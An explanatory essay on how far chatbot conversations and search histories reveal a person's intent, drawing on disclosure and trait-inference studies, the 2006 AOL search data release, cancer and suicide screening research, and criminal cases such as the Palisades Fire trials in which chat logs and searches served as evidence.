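People seem to use the freedom to explain themselves. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had residents of New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand live events using filters, a chatbot or both. They point out that a chatbot user can ask for "something romantic for date night", which no combination of filters can express. But people who had only the chatbot spent 26% more time searching and chose events they valued less, partly because writing prompts tired them and they settled for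 one of the first suggestions. This fatigue may also lead users to stop explaining what they want.

Whether people answer a chatbot's questions depends on how it asks them. In the first of the small studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), all or nearly all participants answered health chatbots' clarifying questions. In the second, which examined the tension between long answers and questions, only 1 in 10 answered directly. The others often asked a related question instead, which could still add context. One participant, for example, mentioned her age while asking for more specific advice. The studies had too few participants to show more than that response rates can vary widely between designs.

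Users correct chatbots often enough that Okada (2024) could sort the corrections into types in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*. Users rephrased their requests, told the chatbot an answer was wrong and negotiated what a word meant. They also often seemed to expect the chatbot to know things it didn't. Linguists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge two speakers assume they share. Someone who assumes the chatbot knows where they live will leave their city out of a question and add it only after getting a useless answer. A chatbot that guesses the city correctly, or has stored it in memory, gives the user less reason to mention it.

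The chatbot also influences where a conversation goes. Karnam and colleagues found that users followed a direction it suggested in 18.3% of exchanges and declined one in 24.6%. It made no suggestion in the rest, so users took up about 43% of the suggestions they received. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period the data covers. A topic the chatbot introduced, as in its offer to explain how bank guards work, may be weak evidence about the user.

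All of this assumes the user wants the chatbot to know the real reason. Someone hiding it can give a false answer to every question.

### What people disclose

Studies of real chat logs often find personal information, but the totals depend heavily on what counts. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, no more than one from each internet address. Commercial software flagged personally identifiable information in over 70% of them. Most of the flagged items were names of people or organizations, and some belonged to fictional characters. Every supposed bank account number the researchers inspected was something else, usually an access code for software.

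The same study also looked for sensitive topics that such software misses, such as drug use and sexual preferences, and found them in almost 15% of conversations. These topics are closer to what an investigator might want, but raising one doesn't necessarily mean the user plans to act. One user asked how to "take down north korea", which falls under politics in the study's categories. Others asked about the age requirement for steroids in Estonia and how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The cannabis question probably does show what the user meant to do, but the North Korea question almost certainly doesn't.

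WildChat users may be more or less open than chatbot users in general. They knew that their conversations would become public, which could have made them more careful, but Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that the service may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

Donated histories avoid part of this problem because most of the conversations took place before anyone asked for them. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of user messages in such histories. Of the messages with personal information, 25.1% concerned jobs and education, 18.7% lifestyle and habits, and 11.6% mental state and mood. Only 0.37% concerned criminal records, or about one in 780 of all user messages. None of the twenty categories was for plans. People could also refuse to donate their histories, and those with something to hide had the most reason to refuse.

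People disclosed things at almost the same rate throughout their histories. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52.2% of their disclosures, and the first disclosure typically came about 14% of the way through. This supports the view that a long chat log contains more about a person than a short one, at least in quantity.

ChatGPT's stored memories give a different view of what people reveal because the system selects what to keep. Dash and colleagues found psychological information, such as a fear of failing at major career decisions, in 52% of the entries they examined. They used seven categories, with intentions, defined as a person's commitment to a plan, separate from desires. This is close to Bratman's distinction and is a rare attempt to label intentions in the philosophical sense. But the 52% covers all seven categories, including emotions and beliefs.

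One model assigned the labels to notes that another model wrote. ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without an explicit request from the user, and the researchers judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had provided.

### What a reader can infer

A log can also reveal things that the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people identified their age, sex, religion or similar traits, then asked a model to guess three traits from the rest. They graded the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model was right when it named a group with the share of that group's members it found. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

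More text helped the model infer some traits much more than others. It typically settled on the correct gender and country within the first 5% of a person's messages, but took 70% to settle on the correct age. By analogy, a long conversation might reveal someone's task almost at once and still leave their goal uncertain at the end.

The model also made mistakes. It took technical subjects as a sign that the user was male, and it classified half of the women as men. It also took fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and it identified nobody over 45. It gave a written explanation for each guess, which could sound convincing even when it relied on a stereotype. A model asked to judge whether someone is dangerous might make similar mistakes about what dangerous people write.

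Zaman and Garimella's test on the 212 people in India who also donated their searches comes closest to a fair comparison of the two records. The table gives the F1 scores for the results mentioned earlier, with the best in each row in bold.

| Trait | ChatGPT log | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** |
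| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The model inferred three traits better from ChatGPT logs and the other three better from Google searches, though several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance in a group of this size. Conversations don't seem to be simply a richer version of searches, since they would then have given better results on nearly every trait. Zaman and Garimella suggest that traits like income show up in focused queries, while education shows in how people discuss things at length. They also found that the model needed a smaller share of a person's Google history than of their chat log to settle on the correct gender or age, though the same share of each may contain very different amounts of text.

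Plans may be harder to infer than traits. Religion and income change little from month to month, so a reader can collect clues about them from hundreds of unrelated messages, whereas a plan may appear only in one conversation or one evening's searches. However, follow-up questions may help far more with plans than with traits.

The panel data in *The New Shape of Search* give a further reason for caution. In February 2026, only 34.1% of sessions that included a chatbot had no other observed web activity. In 18.3% the person used the web only before the chat, and in 10.5% only afterward. Most of the remaining 37.1% had web activity both before and after the chat, or in the middle of it. Activities in the same session were not necessarily related. The researchers, who work for a company that sells services around AI search, also cite a large study that found no drop in people's searching after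 they started using a chatbot. Where that holds, chat logs can supplement search records instead of replacing them.

No published study appears to measure how well a reader can recognize intent from the same people's searches and chats. Lichtenegger and colleagues' design could be extended to do this. Participants would again explain the goal behind each session, and independent readers would try to work out that goal from the logs alone. For a fair comparison, the searches and chats would have to concern similar tasks, and the readers would need to see clicks as well as queries. The study would still mostly test ordinary goals, such as choosing a school or treating a rash, because people planning a crime are unlikely to volunteer, or to report their goals honestly if they do.

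## What a search history reveals over time

A whole conversation is better compared with a search history than with a single query, because search histories can be very long. Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, collected the Google histories of 26 people, who had typed 349,922 queries, an average of about 13,500 each. Assuming three words per query, that is about 40,000 words per person, the length of a short novel.

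A search history should be compared with the same person's chat log over the same period. In a search history, nearby queries also help explain each one. Someone who types "arsenic" one evening could have many reasons. If they searched for "well water test kit" the day before and "filter that removes arsenic" the day after, their purpose is fairly clear, though they never stated it.

### The AOL release

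In the summer of 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, put three months of its users' searches online for researchers. According to AOL's accompanying description, *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the data ran from March 1 to May 31 and contained about 21 million new queries from 657,426 user IDs. That is an average of only 32 queries per ID, so most of these histories contained far fewer queries than the ones Areán's participants donated. AOL had replaced each login with a random number but kept all of an account's queries together under that number. Each entry gave the query and the time, plus the rank and website domain of any result the user clicked.

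*Anything You Search Can Be Used Against You* (Ives and Krotov, 2006) reports that bloggers noticed the data on August 6 and AOL took it down the same day. By then, hundreds of people had reportedly downloaded it, and copies stayed online. On August 9, *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Reporters found her through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the last name Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. "My goodness, it's my whole personal life," she said. AOL apologized, its chief technology officer resigned, and the company fired two employees, including the researcher who had posted the data.

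A handful of queries was enough to establish who Arnold was and where she lived, but her health was harder to infer. She searched for "numb fingers", but she often looked up her friends' ailments, according to a passage from the *Times* that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). Anyone who assumed that every symptom was hers would have wrongly concluded that she had several illnesses.

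Three of another user's searches looked like preparation for a murder, but a longer list of that user's queries gives a different impression. In *The Paradigm Shift on AOL's massive search keyword dump*, a forum member called mouser copied a blog post that singled out user 17556639 for typing "how to kill your wife", "wife killer" and "how to kill a wife". The blogger asked whether this looked like someone "wanting to do something bad". Ives and Krotov reprint 17 of the user's queries. Only those three mention a wife, and eight were for pictures, mostly of dead people. The last two are "car crashes" and "car crash photo".

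A man planning to kill his wife might have typed the first three queries, but so might someone looking for a film or a notorious case. The rest suggest an interest in gruesome pictures. The list doesn't include a woman's name, a place, a date or a purchase, and nothing in it shows that the user had a wife. It isn't enough to establish whether the user was planning a murder.

Some search histories narrow toward a target. Ives and Krotov quote a blogger's description of user 8581027, who searched for sexual material about young children, then for a particular person in a particular place, and later for the same person with a birth date in 1999. That child would have been six or seven. The searches don't prove a plan, but they show the user moving from a topic to an individual, even though the user never explained them.

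The rest of a search history can also make suspicious queries look harmless. Ives and Krotov print a selection of queries from user 1247763 that includes "antique rifle", "sword copy for sale", "Nazi flag authentic" and "Ted Kaczynski", an American who killed people with mail bombs. But the same person also searched for Roman coins, marble busts, Civil War reenactment clothing and a New York antiques show, so the searches for the rifle, sword and flag probably reflect an interest in collecting.

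A person's other searches don't always reveal the intent behind a query. *Still more on the AOL disclosure* (McIntyre, 2006) quotes CNET's example of user 591476, who searched for "how to secretly poison your ex" between a query about bingeing and one about coloring hair. Her other searches concerned dieting, early pregnancy and jail inmates. They suggest a troubled few months, but they don't show whether she was angry, joking or serious about the poison.

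### What researchers can predict from queries

Medical researchers have measured how well software can infer from a search history something the person hasn't yet typed. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) looked for Bing users who had typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They then checked those users' earlier searches for symptoms such as itchy skin or dark urine, which gave them 1,072 apparent cases. Using only searches made at least a week before the apparent diagnosis, they trained a model to distinguish these people from about 3 million others who had searched for the symptoms but never for the cancer.

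At a strict setting, the model flagged 52 of the 1,072 people with the apparent diagnosis and 30 people without it. It was therefore about 4,900 times more likely to flag someone with the apparent diagnosis than someone without it. Still, more than a third of its flags were wrong, and it missed 95% of the cases. The most informative clue was the number of different symptoms a person had searched for, and the order of those searches also helped. Much of the evidence therefore came from the pattern of searches over time, which a single query can't show.

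White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, applied a similar design to lung cancer, with 5,443 cases among 4.8 million people who had searched for symptoms. The model found 3% of cases at a rate of one false positive per 100,000 people without the apparent diagnosis, and 57% at one per 1,000. A year before the apparent diagnosis, it still found 39% at the one-per-1,000 rate. But some of its best clues were about the kind of person searching. Its predictions improved with estimates of whether the user was male or poor, both of which are associated with smoking, and whether the area had many older homes, which may lack protection against radon gas. A model can predict well from such clues even if they reveal nothing about an individual's own circumstances.

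Neither study had medical records, so both relied on people typing the truth about a diagnosis. The pancreatic study offered some support for this assumption, since over 40% of the apparent patients searched for treatments in the following weeks, compared with 0.5% of the others at any time. Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, used confirmed diagnoses instead and got much weaker results. They recruited women whom doctors had referred to a London hospital with suspected cancer and obtained Google histories from 235 of them, 61 of whom had cancer.

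| Study | Cases and others | Cases found | False positives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paparrizos and colleagues | 1,072 and 3.0 million | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | About 4,900 |
| White and Horvitz, strict setting | 5,443 and 4.8 million | 3% | 1 in 100,000 | About 3,000 |
| White and Horvitz, looser setting | 5,443 and 4.8 million | 57% | 1 in 1,000 | 570 |
| Barcroft and colleagues, stricter setting | 61 and 174 | 36% | 8 in 100 | 4.5 |
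| Barcroft and colleagues, looser setting | 61 and 174 | 62% | 38 in 100 | 1.6 |

The small sample probably explains part of the drop, but the comparison group matters too. All the women in the London study had been referred for worrying symptoms, so those without cancer had much the same reasons to search as those with it. The earlier studies used a much broader comparison group, which Barcroft and colleagues suspect made the results too optimistic. People in different situations can ask similar questions, as with the novelist who asked about bank guards.

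Barcroft and colleagues also gave the women a questionnaire about their symptoms, which allows a rough comparison between people's searches and their answers to direct questions. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen woman with cancer above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The model using only the questionnaire scored 0.62. The model using only searches scored 0.82 among the 153 women who had looked up health conditions, and adding the questionnaire lowered the score to 0.77. These scores include a correction for the small sample, and a checklist is a poor substitute for a conversation. Still, people's searches can contain evidence that their answers to direct questions leave out.

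Research on suicide is closer to the question of intent than research on cancer, whose symptoms don't depend on what the patient decides. Areán and colleagues matched 30 suicide attempts with search records and compared each person's searches in the 7, 15, 30 and 60 days before an attempt with that person's usual behavior. On average, at least one measure was unusual before 58% of attempts. The measures included how often and at what time of day the person searched, and how many queries concerned suicide methods or anger.

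That 58% can't be compared with the detection rates in the cancer studies. The researchers had no group of people who hadn't attempted suicide, so they could not calculate how many such people the same changes would flag. They also looked at 11 kinds of change, and some would appear unusual by chance. In a typical history, only about 1.2% of queries matched any of the ten warning signs the researchers looked for.

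A larger study followed 485 people with suicidal thoughts, who answered surveys every two weeks for a year and were asked to donate their searches. *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* (Comtois, Smythe and colleagues, 2026) reports 124 suicide attempts by 81 participants. The paper describes how the study was run and does not establish how well the searches predicted the attempts. In the earlier pilot, some people searched more and more until the attempt, while others did the same but stopped a day before it. Software that looked for only one pattern would miss the other.

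Even an explicit query may not reveal how a person will act. In a review of earlier work, *How Search Engine Data Enhance the Understanding of Determinants of Suicide* (2019) notes that Americans who search for ways to kill themselves resemble the population that attempts suicide but not the one that dies by it.

### Why queries and clicks are useful evidence

People usually type queries to get an answer and have no audience to impress. Comtois and colleagues make this point when favoring search histories over social media, where users may want to present themselves well. They also cite research finding that stigmatized conditions appear more often in searches than in posts. The argument is weaker against chatbots, since most chatbot conversations have no human audience either. But a chatbot may refuse a request or change its answer depending on the reason given, so a user can gain by inventing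 a better reason, whereas a traditional search engine doesn't ask for one.

A false query also tends to return unhelpful results. Someone who wants to know whether a drug shows up in a blood test has to search for roughly that. This makes a query fairly reliable evidence of what the person wanted to know. Prosecutors depend on this when they show searches to juries, but a query is much less reliable evidence of why the person wanted to know.

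Clicks add evidence of intent to a list of queries, because they show which result the user chose over others. After searching for "tobacco jaw pain", AOL user 1247763 clicked on quit-assist.com, so they may have been thinking of quitting. After "Ted Kaczynski", they clicked on postmodernism.com, which suggests more interest in ideas than in bombs, though a domain name is weak evidence.

A result's rank helps show how much a click reveals about intent. People often open whatever is near the top, so a click on the first result may mean little, while reaching the fortieth takes effort. Even then, the user chose the page from its title and a short description, and may have left as soon as it loaded. AOL recorded about 19.4 million clicks, but nearly 17 million searches, including requests for another page of results, led to no click.

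AOL's data didn't show which page of a website someone had opened. But the times were accurate to the second, and World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* warned that some websites might be able to match those times to their own visitor records. An investigator with both sets of records could then see which page the person had opened. Chatbots usually give one answer instead of a list of results, so the user doesn't choose which result to open.

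### What queries leave out

A search history seldom includes the reason for a search and often doesn't show who made it. Several people may share a device, and Bing's identifier can't connect one person's searches on different computers, as Paparrizos and colleagues point out. Even when the user is known, the search may be about somebody else. Barcroft and colleagues had to remove queries about pets, such as "cat bleeding pain", from their medical data.

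After police visited her home in Suffolk County, on Long Island, New York, in the summer of 2013, Michele Catalano wrote that six agents had come because of her family's Google searches. She said that she had looked for pressure cookers, her husband for backpacks, and her son for news about the Boston Marathon bombing, The Washington Times (2013) reported. That April, bombs made from pressure cookers and hidden in backpacks had killed three people at the marathon and wounded more than 260, according to Inquirer News' *New York man questioned on computer search history* (2013). In Catalano's account, the family's innocent searches had looked like a terrorist's when combined.

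The police gave a different explanation. NBC New York reported that a computer company had alerted detectives to searches for "pressure cooker bombs" and "backpacks" on a former employee's work computer. The former employee was Catalano's husband, and JD Journal (2013) pointed out that the tip came from his old employer, not Google. Detectives questioned him and found no crime. In *False Positives and Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2013), Schneier first treated the visit as an overreaction, but thought it less of one after learning the search included the word "bomb".

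Together, the two searches were weaker evidence than they seemed because they weren't independent. News reports about Boston mentioned both pressure cookers and backpacks, so anyone following the story had a reason to search for both. Detectives couldn't tell from the log alone whether the man was curious about the attack or wanted to copy it, so they had to ask him. A reverse warrant, a court order to name every user who typed certain words, could identify many people in the same position.

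A chat log might have included the man's reason for asking. He could have told a chatbot that he was reading about the Boston bombing and didn't understand how the bombs had worked. Or he could have typed only "pressure cooker bombs", leaving the police just as uncertain.

### A year of searches and a year of chats

Suppose Paul, a warehouse supervisor in Ohio, is fired in March by Greg, who owns the business. If Paul searches 8.5 times a day, the median among Areán's participants, he makes about 3,100 searches in a year. He also enters 900 prompts across 150 chatbot conversations. These are some of the entries.

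| Month | Search history | Chat log |
|---|---|---|
| March | "fired without notice ohio"; opens a law firm's page | "Greg fired me after eleven years and still owes me $4,300. I could kill him." |
| April | Greg's name, on six different days; opens his business profile | Asks for help with a résumé and two cover letters |
| June | Greg's name and "home address" at 11:40 p.m.; opens county property records | Asks for a polite letter requesting unpaid wages |
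| June, the next morning | "how to serve small claims papers"; opens the county court's page | Nothing |
| September | "heart attack symptoms left arm"; opens a hospital's page | "Dad's home from the hospital. What can he eat?" |

The chat log shows why Paul was angry, which his searches don't. It includes the amount of money, the length of his employment and a sentence that sounds like a threat. Judging by the log, the heart symptoms were probably his father's, but someone with only the search history could easily conclude that Paul was ill.

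But the chat log doesn't show that Paul looked for Greg's home. The search history does, and it also shows that he looked up how to serve court papers the next morning, which most likely explains the earlier search. A reader who saw only the threat and the address search might reasonably call the police. The visit to the court's page makes a lawsuit much more likely than an attack, although it doesn't rule out an attack.

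If Paul had been planning to attack Greg, he would still have needed the address, but he wouldn't have needed to tell a chatbot why. His search history might then have contained the address but no court page, while his chat log contained one angry sentence in March, followed by months of job applications.

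## How courts have read searches and chats as evidence of a state of mind

A court reading a log has an easier job than a provider looking for dangerous users. By the time of a trial, the defendant, the date and usually the harm are known, so jurors only have to decide what the defendant did and meant. American prosecutors have used search histories to help show this for years. Levenson reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* that legal experts think the law treats chats and Google searches similarly.

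### Searches about a death

In 2025 a jury found Brian Walshe guilty of murdering his wife, Ana. Prosecutors had shown the jurors that he searched Google for "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" and for whether someone can be charged with murder when the victim hasn't been found. Few people whose wife has just disappeared would search for both unless they had a body to hide.

The searches are therefore very strong evidence that Walshe knew his wife was dead, but much weaker evidence of how she died. A man might type them after a planned killing, after killing his wife in a sudden rage, or after finding her dead and panicking. Innocent people who find a body usually call for help, so the searches still point toward a killing. They can't show whether he planned it, because he would have had a body to dispose of either way.

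Karen Read was accused of killing her boyfriend, a Boston police officer found dead in the snow outside a house. At her trials, the lawyers disagreed about when a witness had asked Google how "long to die in cold". The defense said the witness searched hours before anyone reported finding the officer, which would mean she already knew he was lying outside. The prosecution said she searched after he was found, and that Read had asked her to.

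The query sounds like guilty knowledge if the witness typed it when the defense says she did, but like a frightened question about whether he might still be alive if she typed it when the prosecution says. Only the time can show which reading is right, and experts disagreed about whether the phone's time stamp recorded when she typed the query or when she opened the browser tab. A jury eventually acquitted Read of the most serious charges, but the verdict doesn't show how the jurors interpreted the query. If the witness had used a chatbot, she might have added that they had just found him, which would have helped settle the question, or she might have typed the same few words.

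### The Palisades Fire

Jurors at Jonathan Rinderknecht's trials saw a much larger record, which included both searches and chats. Shortly after midnight on January 1, 2025, a brush fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades, a wealthy part of Los Angeles. Firefighters soon contained it, but prosecutors said it smoldered in the roots until strong winds revived it on January 7. The resulting Palisades Fire killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings. Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had been on the hill around the time the first fire began. The federal complaint, *USA v. Rinderknecht* (2025), accuses him of having "maliciously" damaged property by fire, so the prosecution had to prove his state of mind as well as the act.

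Prosecutors placed the Palisades fire suspect on the hill using phone location data, security cameras and his calls to 911, 16 of them in quick succession (Newsday, 2026). He also admitted carrying a barbecue lighter on the trail. But prosecutors offered no direct evidence at the first trial that he had lit the fire, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026). They argued that he had a motive because he was alone on New Year's Eve, furious about inequality, and wanted revenge on society. Much of the evidence for this motive came from what he had typed.

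The lead investigator, Michael Montevidoni, reviewed more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT and testified that Rinderknecht used it as a "diary". Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* that Rinderknecht asked "Why am I so angry all the time?" and wrote that loneliness and the cost of living made him anxious. He also requested dozens of images on themes such as rich people dining in an advanced city, indifferent to the suffering around them. About six months before the fire, he asked for an image of a burning forest with people running away from it. ChatGPT at first refused his more violent requests, in one case because its rules did not allow "the depiction of widespread suffering". He answered "That's the reality", and another time he cursed at it, according to News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on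 LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026).

His searches covered similar ground in far fewer words. They included "fires burning against a wealthy city" and "kill all the billionaires", though Claims Journal reports that he typed a version of the second on Reddit. He also repeatedly looked up Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The search about fires, only six words long, comes as close to the alleged crime as any of the reported prompts.

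The chat log also showed how he felt and for how long. But prosecutors had other evidence of this. Passengers from two Uber rides on January 1, one of them 35 minutes long, testified that he had ranted about politics and the state of the world.

Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, told the first jury that his client's views were irrelevant and that the question was whether the government could prove he set the fire (Hannah, Watt and Andone, *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*). The two sides interpreted the main items of evidence as follows.

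| What he typed | Prosecution's reading | Defense's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for images of fire, flood and fleeing crowds | Anger at inequality, which gave him a motive for arson | His social views have no bearing on whether he lit the fire |
| "Why am I so angry all the time?" | Rage and loneliness that led to revenge on society | Whether jurors like him is beside the point |
| A question about fault for a fire started by a cigarette | An attempt to put an innocent cause on record | The behavior of a concerned citizen who had called 911 |
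| Searches for Luigi Mangione | Support for violence against the powerful | Looking someone up doesn't make a person an arsonist |

The cigarette question is the hardest of these to interpret. After calling 911, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is "at fault" when their cigarettes start a fire. Neither side claimed that a cigarette had started this fire, so the question matters only for why he asked it. Federal investigators had ruled cigarettes out, and the defense blamed New Year's fireworks.

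Prosecutors pointed out that he had screen-recorded both the 911 calls and the question, which suggests that he wanted to be able to show them to someone. An arsonist preparing an excuse would want that, but so might a smoker who feared he had caused the fire, or an innocent man near it who expected people to blame him.

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) quotes Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, on chat logs: "There's no guessing at what your thought process is". Rinderknecht's case still required some guessing, because the prosecution asked jurors to take the angry messages as sincere and the cigarette question as staged. Both can be true, since a person may confide in a chatbot for months and then use it to build an alibi. But the wording alone doesn't show which messages were sincere and which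 was staged, so the prosecution had to rely on what he did, especially the screen recording.

Haney also pointed out that investigators had found no searches about arson or the best way to start a fire, and no purchases of materials for one. On Bratman's account, someone with a plan still has details to work out, and Rinderknecht could have asked about them in any of 8,000 interactions. The lack of such questions is evidence against a carefully prepared arson, but only weak evidence against an impulsive one, because people don't need instructions to light dry brush with a lighter.

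The most explicit threat in the reported chats came at least five months after the fire. Montevidoni testified that in the summer of 2025 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. Rinderknecht also asked whether the executive had security cameras, whether he had children and whether they were home. Unlike the reported prompts from before the fire, these messages included a target, a stated purpose and practical questions, but they concerned a different crime.

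### What the judge let the logs prove

Judge Anne Hwang kept the generated images from the first jury after Haney called them "very, very prejudicial", but she let prosecutors show the prompts. That is a sensible distinction for evidence of intent, because Rinderknecht wrote the prompts, while a model chose many of the details in the images.

Hwang also told jurors that the ChatGPT records, searches and other media the defendant had consumed were not evidence of the central arson claims. She had admitted them as evidence of his potential motive, state of mind or intent. If jurors already believed he had lit the fire, the logs could help them decide whether he had done so maliciously. Taken literally, the instruction did not let them infer from his anger that he had lit it.

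That limit removed much of the logs' value, because the main dispute was over how the fire had started. Two residents and a security guard testified that they had heard fireworks or seen flashes of light, and that two of them had then seen teenagers running down the trail. A log proving that Rinderknecht hated the rich would not have weakened the explanation that fireworks started the fire. And because someone who deliberately sets fire to brush above a neighborhood has few innocent reasons for doing so, proof of the act would have largely proved malice without any chats.

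The instruction is also hard to follow, because a motive ordinarily makes guilt more likely. Suppose the physical evidence left a juror at even odds, and an arsonist were three times as likely as an innocent man on that hill to have typed such things. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt would rise to 75%. That is far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but a juror who overestimated that threefold ratio might think the evidence was enough to convict.

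Montevidoni was more careful about intent under cross-examination. When Haney asked whether he believed Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down rich people's houses, he replied that he couldn't "speak to the intentions of the defendant".

Expert witnesses disagreed about how much weight to give such evidence. Kevin Kelm, a specialist in arsonists' behavior, testified that Rinderknecht's conduct was consistent with that of an arsonist seeking revenge on society. But it could be just as consistent with being lonely, angry and innocent, and a likelihood ratio requires the probability of the conduct both if he was guilty and if he was innocent. Edward Nordskog, a former fire investigator who testified for the defense, said that linking a person to a fire takes "physical, tangible evidence". When a prosecutor asked him about the ChatGPT history, he said that information from the scene had carried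 more weight in his analysis, according to Firehouse's *Lachman Fire Suspect's Actions Not Those of Arsonist* (2026).

### Two juries

FOX 11's *Palisades Fire trial* reports that the first jury deliberated for 13 hours over two days and split 10–2 for acquittal. Hwang declared a mistrial on June 26, 2026.

One of the ten, who gave her name as Syrena, told reporters that the prosecution's use of the chats had made her angry. "I talk to ChatGPT all the time," she said in an interview broadcast in *Palisades fire arson case ends in mistrial* (Futterman, 2026). She felt prosecutors were putting down Rinderknecht's character "for just being human". TechSpot (2026) reports that apparently the same juror also told CBS LA she didn't believe the logs proved anything.

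Prosecutors presented the messages as typical of an angry arsonist. Syrena considered how often harmless people like her write to ChatGPT in the same way, so she was in effect estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio. One juror's habits are a very small sample, but the prosecution gave her little else to base an estimate on.

The chats weren't her only reason for voting not guilty. She said that the prosecution hadn't shown Rinderknecht was alone in the area before the fire, and that even if he had started it, other people's negligence had contributed to the later disaster. She spoke only for herself, so her comments don't show how the other nine regarded the chats. In Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026), a Loyola law professor said that prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive, and that at least some jurors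 did not find it so. Another lawyer in the same article thought the hardest part of the case was connecting the January 1 fire to the one on January 7, and nothing Rinderknecht typed could help prove that connection.

At his retrial that fall, prosecutors again told jurors that anger and loneliness had driven him, according to *Prosecutors Make Strong Case Against Palisades Arsonist in Second Trial* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that the jury convicted him on both arson counts on November 20, after a 14-day retrial, and that the court will sentence him on March 17, 2027. The first jury had also considered a third charge, of setting timber on fire.

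The clearest change between the trials was that Rinderknecht testified at the second. During the first, his lawyer said he was not expected to testify, KRDO reported. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors at the second trial cited his testimony as key evidence in convicting him. The retrial also had a new jury, and prosecutors had had months to respond to a defense they had already seen. His testimony is still the best-supported explanation for the conviction, because it is the one jurors gave.

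The chats could have mattered indirectly. When a defendant testifies, prosecutors can ask him why he typed something, and jurors can decide whether they believe his answer. Cross-examination is thus one way to pursue Anscombe's "Why?", which a log leaves unanswered. But the jurors' reported comments don't establish whether the chats mattered in this way here.

### Other chats in court

In April 2026 Florida prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh with murdering Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, two graduate students at the University of South Florida. According to the affidavit Levenson describes, Abugharbieh had asked ChatGPT a few days before the students disappeared what happens if someone puts a person in a black garbage bag and throws them in a dumpster. When ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked, "How would they find out". Investigators later found Limon's body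 in a garbage bag. Abugharbieh had not entered a plea when Levenson's article appeared.

The other questions in the affidavit, such as "Will my neighbors hear my gun" and "What does missing endangered adult mean", also include no explanation, and almost any of them could have been a search query. The exception is "How would they find out", which makes sense only after the previous turn. ChatGPT's reply had also given him a chance to say that he was joking or writing a story. He allegedly asked about getting caught instead, which makes the exchange more suspicious than the first question alone.

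Timing matters even more. A question about disposing of a body may show only that someone wants to hide the death if it comes afterward, as Walshe's searches did. If the question comes days before a disappearance, it is evidence of a plan, and a search made on the same date would be equally strong evidence.

Waldvogel and De Vynck, reporting for *The Washington Post*, searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. Many more investigations and lawsuits probably involve such logs, because neither police nor the parties to a civil case have to present everything they obtain.

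Police suspected Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student, of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. At about 3:47 on the morning of the incident, he asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in, what would happen if he had smashed up several cars, and whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. He phrased the question about smashing cars as a hypothetical, but its timing and his question about being identified make it close to a confession.

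In a Michigan civil case, a tire salesman being sued by his former employer had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier. The employer said this showed he had tampered with evidence. The judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees and called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information.

In these cases the most damaging text is often a short question about detection or blame. Walshe asked whether prosecutors could charge someone without a body, and the salesman asked whether a deleted email was really gone. People ask such questions because they need the answer, whether they use a chatbot or a search engine. This helps explain why so much chat evidence in court resembles search evidence.

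The case of Darren Zhou, in Palm Beach County, Florida, supports the opposite view. According to a police affidavit, Zhou told ChatGPT over about two months that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He allegedly described how he would wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and then shoot her. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local police. A search history might have contained her name and the practice schedule, but probably not the alleged plan to rape and kill her.

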